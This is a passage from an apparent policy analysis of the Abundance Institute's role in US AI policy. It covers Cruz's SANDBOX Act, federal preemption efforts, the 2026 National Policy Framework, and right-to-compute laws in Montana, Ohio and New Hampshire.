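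The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, named three supporters: the institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council. These are prominent names for such a small organisation to appear beside. The institute also comes first in the committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*, but only because the 25 names, which include Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, are in alphabetical order. Alphabetical order doesn't explain the announcement's choice of three, but Cruz's staff may simply have wanted a think tank beside two trade groups.

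The endorsement is the only documented tie between the institute and Cruz. The Senate Commerce Committee quoted eleven supporters of the moratorium in its *ICYMI* that June, but not the institute. There is no known joint event, co-written article or move of staff between the institute and Cruz. Cruz's co-author on a 2024 article against Biden's AI policy was former senator Phil Gramm. Private contact is quite possible, since Cruz's office had to get the endorsement somehow, but it could have done so after finishing the bill.

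Writers who have examined the bill closely do not credit the Abundance Institute with it. The New Republic describes Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, as "central to" it. Kraus's long analysis of Cruz's AI agenda cites the Chamber, the Business Roundtable and the Foundation for American Innovation on which federal rules hinder AI, but does not mention the Institute.

Public Citizen argued that the bill would let companies test unsafe products on the public. "Public safety should never be made optional," its advocate J.B. Branch told Common Dreams (*Advocates Warn Against Ted Cruz's Industry-Friendly 'Sandbox' for AI*). Cruz replied at a hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would have to follow the same laws as everyone else.

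As Cruz said, OSTP could not waive acts of Congress, override state laws or remove existing rights to sue. But it could waive regulations that Congress expressly ordered agencies to write, and those often contain the details that protect consumers. The Chamber, for example, has asked the government to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. Relaxing a rule like that would help the lender but make it harder for the borrower to spot a mistake. In December 2025 the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 groups, wrote to congressional leaders with "significant concerns" about the bill.

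### The December order and the National Policy Framework

Late in 2025, Republicans tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that "threaten to stymie innovation". Under the order, states with such laws could lose some BEAD money. It also created a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

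Trump's order matches the institute's comment more closely than any other federal proposal. Nine months earlier, Chilson and Smith had asked for an executive order against the patchwork of state laws, conditions on BEAD money and litigation under the Commerce Clause. Trump's order combined all three. But the institute wanted the government to support private lawsuits, whereas Trump directed it to bring its own. The order also left out the institute's proposals to exempt federal contractors from state AI rules and to give states with friendly laws faster permits.

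The combination is unusual enough to take seriously as possible evidence of the institute's influence. By December, however, Cruz's moratorium had made the BEAD condition familiar to everyone in the debate. Others were also working on state laws, and the institute's comment cites a February 2025 Andreessen Horowitz paper on the roles of Congress and the states. The order matches the institute's proposals fairly well, and there is reasonable evidence that the institute made them first, but no official has publicly credited the institute.

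The order also called for recommendations to Congress, which the White House published on 20 March 2026 as the National Policy Framework. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* explains that the administration wants Congress to preempt state rules on AI development, on the use of AI for otherwise lawful activities, and on developers' responsibility when others use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general police powers, zoning laws and control over their own use of AI. The framework also supports sandboxes and the release of federal data, and opposes a new federal AI regulator.

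Chilson's six requests to Congress had included preemption, protection from liability for other people's misuse, and open data. Reason's writer also read the clause on lawful use as in effect a right to compute. But the document is only four pages long and has little distinctive wording to compare, and Andreessen Horowitz had also asked for preemption of state restrictions on "model development."

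Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, defended the framework against critics who called it empty. He compared it to a term sheet, the short list of demands that parties exchange before negotiating a business deal. He argued that each section takes a position on bills already before Congress. He also rejected the charge that the framework would strip states of power and offer nothing in return, saying that six of its seven sections deal with other matters, such as child safety, fraud and electricity bills.

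Chilson was less convincing about immunity. Critics had compared the framework to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Chilson called this "exactly backward" because ordinary tort law, under which people sue for harm, would still apply to AI companies. That is an important limit, but the framework would stop states from creating new penalties for developers whose models other people misuse, and Chilson's own 2025 comment had proposed a law to "limit liability" for harm caused by third parties. Critics are right that developers would get a legal protection that most other companies lack, though calling it complete immunity would be an exaggeration.

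Reason, a libertarian magazine, liked much of the framework but doubted that Congress would pass it. The magazine also found the section against government censorship ironic, because the administration had just punished Anthropic for refusing its demands.

### A break with the administration

Chilson supported Trump's AI policy until it began to restrict the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company shut off the models for all customers to comply.

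Chilson and Thierer attacked the decision in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an article in Chilson's newsletter, Out of Control. They had already opposed a suggestion by Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, that the government license AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. They considered export controls worse, because a company can at least plan for a known approval process. In this case, a few officials had withdrawn a product used by millions of people and had not published their reasons. Chilson and Thierer also disagreed with Anthropic's own policies and accused the company of whipping up panic about AI.

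They proposed that Congress pass a law on the safety of the most advanced models, with clear standards and civilian control. Chilson had told Congress in 2024 that existing law already covered most harms, but he now wanted a new statute, partly to restrain the government. The article shows that the institute's head of AI policy will criticise an administration whose favour he presumably values. Writing for the Cato Institute in July, Londoño (2026) made a similar criticism in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*.

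### After the November 2026 elections

Congress has still not preempted state AI laws. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that members of the House released a bipartisan draft in June 2026 that would do so for three years. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would also impose federal duties, including twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

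By then Cruz was looking beyond deregulation. In September he was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, according to a Semafor report that cited people with knowledge of the talks (cited in LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In October Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, proposed her own framework, which would give the federal government a role in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

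Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith (2026) think the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) hopes this will push both parties towards light regulation, but it could as easily produce no law.

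The SANDBOX Act has much poorer prospects. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2750*, shows no progress by May 2026 beyond the bill's referral to Cruz's own committee on the day he introduced it. It still drew an attack in September from two researchers in the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. Unless both chambers pass it first, the bill will expire with the current Congress in early January, when Cruz will also lose the chairmanship that gave him control over its progress.

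## Testimony in state legislatures and the right to compute

The Abundance Institute's staff were asking states to pass AI laws while Congress debated blocking such laws. They mostly promoted a right to compute, the limit on government restrictions that Chilson had also requested from Congress. Montana enacted the first such law in April 2025. Over the following year, Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault presented the institute's case to legislators in Ohio, Montana and New Hampshire.

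### Montana's act

The main rule in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is that any government action restricting the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The legislature justified the rule by finding that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression already include a right to own and use technology.

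The definitions make the rule very broad. Computational resources include almost anything that stores, processes or transmits information, from sensors to software. Government actions include laws, local ordinances, permits and tests, whether they come from the state, a county or a town. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive measure could serve. The act gives four examples:

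- making sure that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes
- preventing or ending nuisances caused by data centres

Other interests can also qualify. The remaining clauses are routine. They leave intellectual property rights and federal law unchanged, keep the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part, and make the act effective immediately.

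The act's only new duty applies to organisations that let a "critical" AI system control a critical infrastructure facility. They must write a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account a recognised framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The duty is light because organisations can write the policy after they start using the system, with no deadline, and the act sets no penalty. A system counts as critical if it makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. The stricter original bill, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), required shutdown capabilities for these facilities, but a Senate committee replaced that requirement with the policy.

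### A licence for large training runs

To see how the test would work, suppose a Montana agency required companies to get a licence before training any AI model with more than a set amount of computing power, and a company sued.

The licence is a permit, so it counts as a government action, and training a model uses computational resources. The agency might argue that unlicensed training is no longer a "lawful" purpose, but that reasoning would exempt every restriction from the act, so a court would probably ask whether training was lawful before the rule. The act also describes the restrictions it covers as infringing "fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could treat those words as the legislature's opinion of all such restrictions, or as something the company has to prove, which would make the act much weaker.

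If the company met that requirement, the agency would have to justify the licence. Stopping someone from using a model to build a biological weapon is not among the four examples, but it is surely an interest of the highest order. Necessity would be harder to show, because the agency would need evidence that models above its threshold are dangerous. Narrow tailoring would be harder still, because the licence would cover even an enormous weather model and the agency could instead test finished models for dangerous abilities. The licence would probably fail, while a rule limited to models with proven dangerous abilities would have a better chance.

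The outcome could be quite different if the legislature itself enacted the licence requirement. The right to compute is an ordinary statute, which a later statute can override. The company would then have to rely on the Montana constitution, and judges are not bound by legislators' opinion of what it protects.

### Who wrote it

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, sponsored the bill. According to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), the legislature assigned it a drafter on 23 September 2024. The Senate passed it 50–0 and the House 61–38, and the governor signed it on 16 April 2025.

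It is less clear who gave Zolnikov the idea. One candidate is the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank. Its chief executive, Kendall Cotton, discussed the act's history on a podcast, Frazier and Cotton's *Scaling Laws* (2026), but that is not evidence that Frontier wrote the act. The host, Kevin Frazier, is a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, which shows only that the two groups were in contact a year later. Adam Thierer has argued for a right to compute for decades, but said he had no part in writing the original bill, according to the R Street Institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*.

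The Abundance Institute's earliest known support dates from March 2025, when it recommended a right to compute to the White House and Barkley praised Zolnikov's bill in a newspaper article. The Senate had already passed the bill. Barkley's article described a "human-in-the-loop" safeguard, with a mechanism for returning control to people and annual testing. The enacted law has neither, and the Senate committee had dropped the shutdown requirement about three weeks before the article appeared. Someone who had helped write the bill would probably have known that. The institute's staff may still have advised Zolnikov in 2024, but the evidence is against crediting them with the law.

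The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) then adopted a model Right to Compute Act that states could easily copy. Its members approved the model at their July 2025 meeting in Indianapolis, and ALEC published it after its board agreed. The R Street article describes the model as "essentially identical" to Montana's law. ALEC's Jake Morabito writes in *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) that Montana's act "helped inspire" the model.

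### Ohio and New Hampshire

Two Ohio Republicans, Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou, introduced House Bill 392 on 7 July 2025, shortly before ALEC's vote. The bill would stop local governments and state agencies from restricting the lawful use of computing unless they met a test like Montana's. Unlike Montana's act, it expressly exempts the legislature.

Barkley endorsed the bill in the Abundance Institute's *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), a 27 October letter to the committee considering it, and suggested two changes. The first was to adopt Montana's definition of a compelling interest, because Ohio's looser wording might let regulators justify almost anything in the name of safety. The second was to add a section explaining how people and companies could dispute a restriction, from informal talks to formal appeals.

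The committee adopted a small part of the first suggestion. The Legislative Service Commission's *Amendment No. AM_136_1295* inserted "in protecting the public" after "highest order", as in Montana's act. But the committee's version, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, still lacks Montana's requirement that no "less restrictive means" would work. Its test is only whether the government could achieve its aim "without burdening" lawful computing at all, although the bill separately requires narrow tailoring. The committee did not add a disputes section.

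The committee added those four words after Barkley had asked for them, which is a more specific match than general agreement. But any legislator could also have found them in Montana's law or ALEC's model. Barkley was also not the only witness who wanted a different definition. The libertarian Reason Foundation objected in *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) that towns could use the exception for public nuisances to extract money from data centres. The same amendment narrowed that exception to cover "remediating" nuisances but not "preventing" them, a change Barkley's letter had not requested.

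The disputes section would have been the best evidence of the institute's influence, since it was Barkley's most distinctive request. Chinault later made the same request in New Hampshire in almost the same words.

The Ohio committee approved the amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. As of 22 November, the bill's official page, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*, still showed no Senate hearing. The bill will expire at the end of December unless both chambers pass it.

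New Hampshire's House Bill 1124 more directly targets rules like the invented licence. Chinault, in *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, told a House committee that the bill would prevent bans based only on the "scale, energy use, or computational intensity" of lawful computing. The state would have to point to demonstrable harm instead. Chinault cited the Montana Senate's unanimous vote for that state's bill as a sign of wide support, but did not mention the 38 votes against it in the Montana House. ALEC also supported the New Hampshire bill, which was still before the House committee when the two groups testified.

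A separate proposal, CACR 6, would put the right into New Hampshire's constitution. This would be a much stronger protection, because legislators could not override it with an ordinary law. The amendment would need approval from a supermajority of voters, and by February 2026 Morabito was describing it as something the state had "considered".

### Individuals and data centres

The main objection to these laws is that they protect the owners of data centres more than ordinary people. Few governments try to stop anyone from owning a laptop, but towns try to control where data centres go and how much water and power they use. A right to compute gives the owners a new way to challenge those controls. The legislature can still restrict individuals by passing another law.

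Environmental groups have made this case in Ohio. In *Interested Party Testimony*, Rutschilling (2026) of the Ohio Environmental Council Action Fund asked state senators in June 2026 not to add House Bill 392 to a package of data centre rules. She said the largest data centres use one to five million gallons of water a day. Under the bill, a town that wanted to limit one would have to prove a compelling interest in court, and the bill does not list protecting the local water supply as such an interest.

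The committee's amendment strengthens Rutschilling's objection. It removed "preventing" from the nuisance exception, so a town that acted before its wells ran low could not rely on that exception and would have to persuade the court that some other compelling interest applied. A judge might well accept drinking water as one.

Chinault replies that restrictions on computing hurt students, researchers and small firms first, because they are least able to deal with permits and compliance costs. This is plausible for rules that apply to everyone who writes or uses software. It is much less plausible for rules based on scale, which HB 1124 specifically targets, because a high enough threshold affects only the largest users. Barkley had a better example in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), which pointed to American proposals to make people verify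 themselves before using an app store or buying a smartphone. A right to compute might help an individual fight such a rule, provided an agency or a town had imposed it.

Supporters have been open about the benefit to data centres. The Reason Foundation told Ohio legislators that the country needs more of them, and Barkley's essay argued that a right to compute would help states compete for the projects. The argument for building more data centres is respectable, but it is about economic development, and towns may reasonably want a say in that.

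### The laws Barkley told Montana to avoid

Barkley addressed an interim committee of the Montana legislature on 12 November 2025. The right to compute was already law there, and Barkley's slides, *AI* (2025), put it at the top of a list of policies to follow, marked "DONE in MT!" The list also included Utah's AI sandbox and its law on AI therapy, two bills against sexual deepfakes, a ban on special taxes on AI, a bill confirming that discrimination laws apply to AI, and Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act.

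Every item on this list except the SANDBOX Act, which a state cannot pass, also appears in ALEC's toolkit as a model bill or an example. The institute was not the source of every item; the tax bill, for instance, came from another group, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025). Barkley was largely promoting an agenda that conservative and libertarian groups shared.

Barkley's list of policies not to follow included Colorado's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, New York City's rules on hiring software, and bans on AI therapy in Nevada and Illinois. The list ended with "Hundreds more" proposals, though according to Morabito's toolkit, only about 118 of more than 1,000 state AI bills became law in 2025.

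Colorado's act regulates AI used in important decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 with "concerns" about its effect on industry, and Morabito reported in February 2026 that legislators were trying to fix it before it took effect. One proposal resembled ALEC's bill on discrimination.

Laws on the most advanced models have done much better. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which Barkley listed as pending, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

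These laws also avoid one of the institute's main objections to regulation, which is that only large companies can afford to comply. The RAISE Act's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so startups do not have to meet them.

### Promoting state laws while asking Congress to override them

The institute asked states to pass AI laws in the same year that it asked Congress to override "restrictive" ones. The two requests are consistent if the goal is less regulation. A state can use a right to compute to limit its towns' rules, much as Congress can use preemption to limit those of states. A federal law aimed only at restrictive rules would not affect the main part of Montana's act.

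The requests are harder to reconcile as a view about who should decide. Barkley held up Montana as a model for other states, which makes sense only if states are free to try different approaches, as California and New York were also doing.

AI therapy is the most awkward case for the institute because Utah regulates it while Nevada and Illinois ban it, so a company operating in all three states faces the kind of patchwork the institute complains about. Barkley recommended Utah's law and rejected the other two, but a federal law would need a general rule for telling them apart. The Pelican Institute's *A Foundation to Build Upon* notes with approval that the White House framework would preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". Utah's law also imposes burdens, and a court might disagree with the Abundance Institute about which ones are undue.
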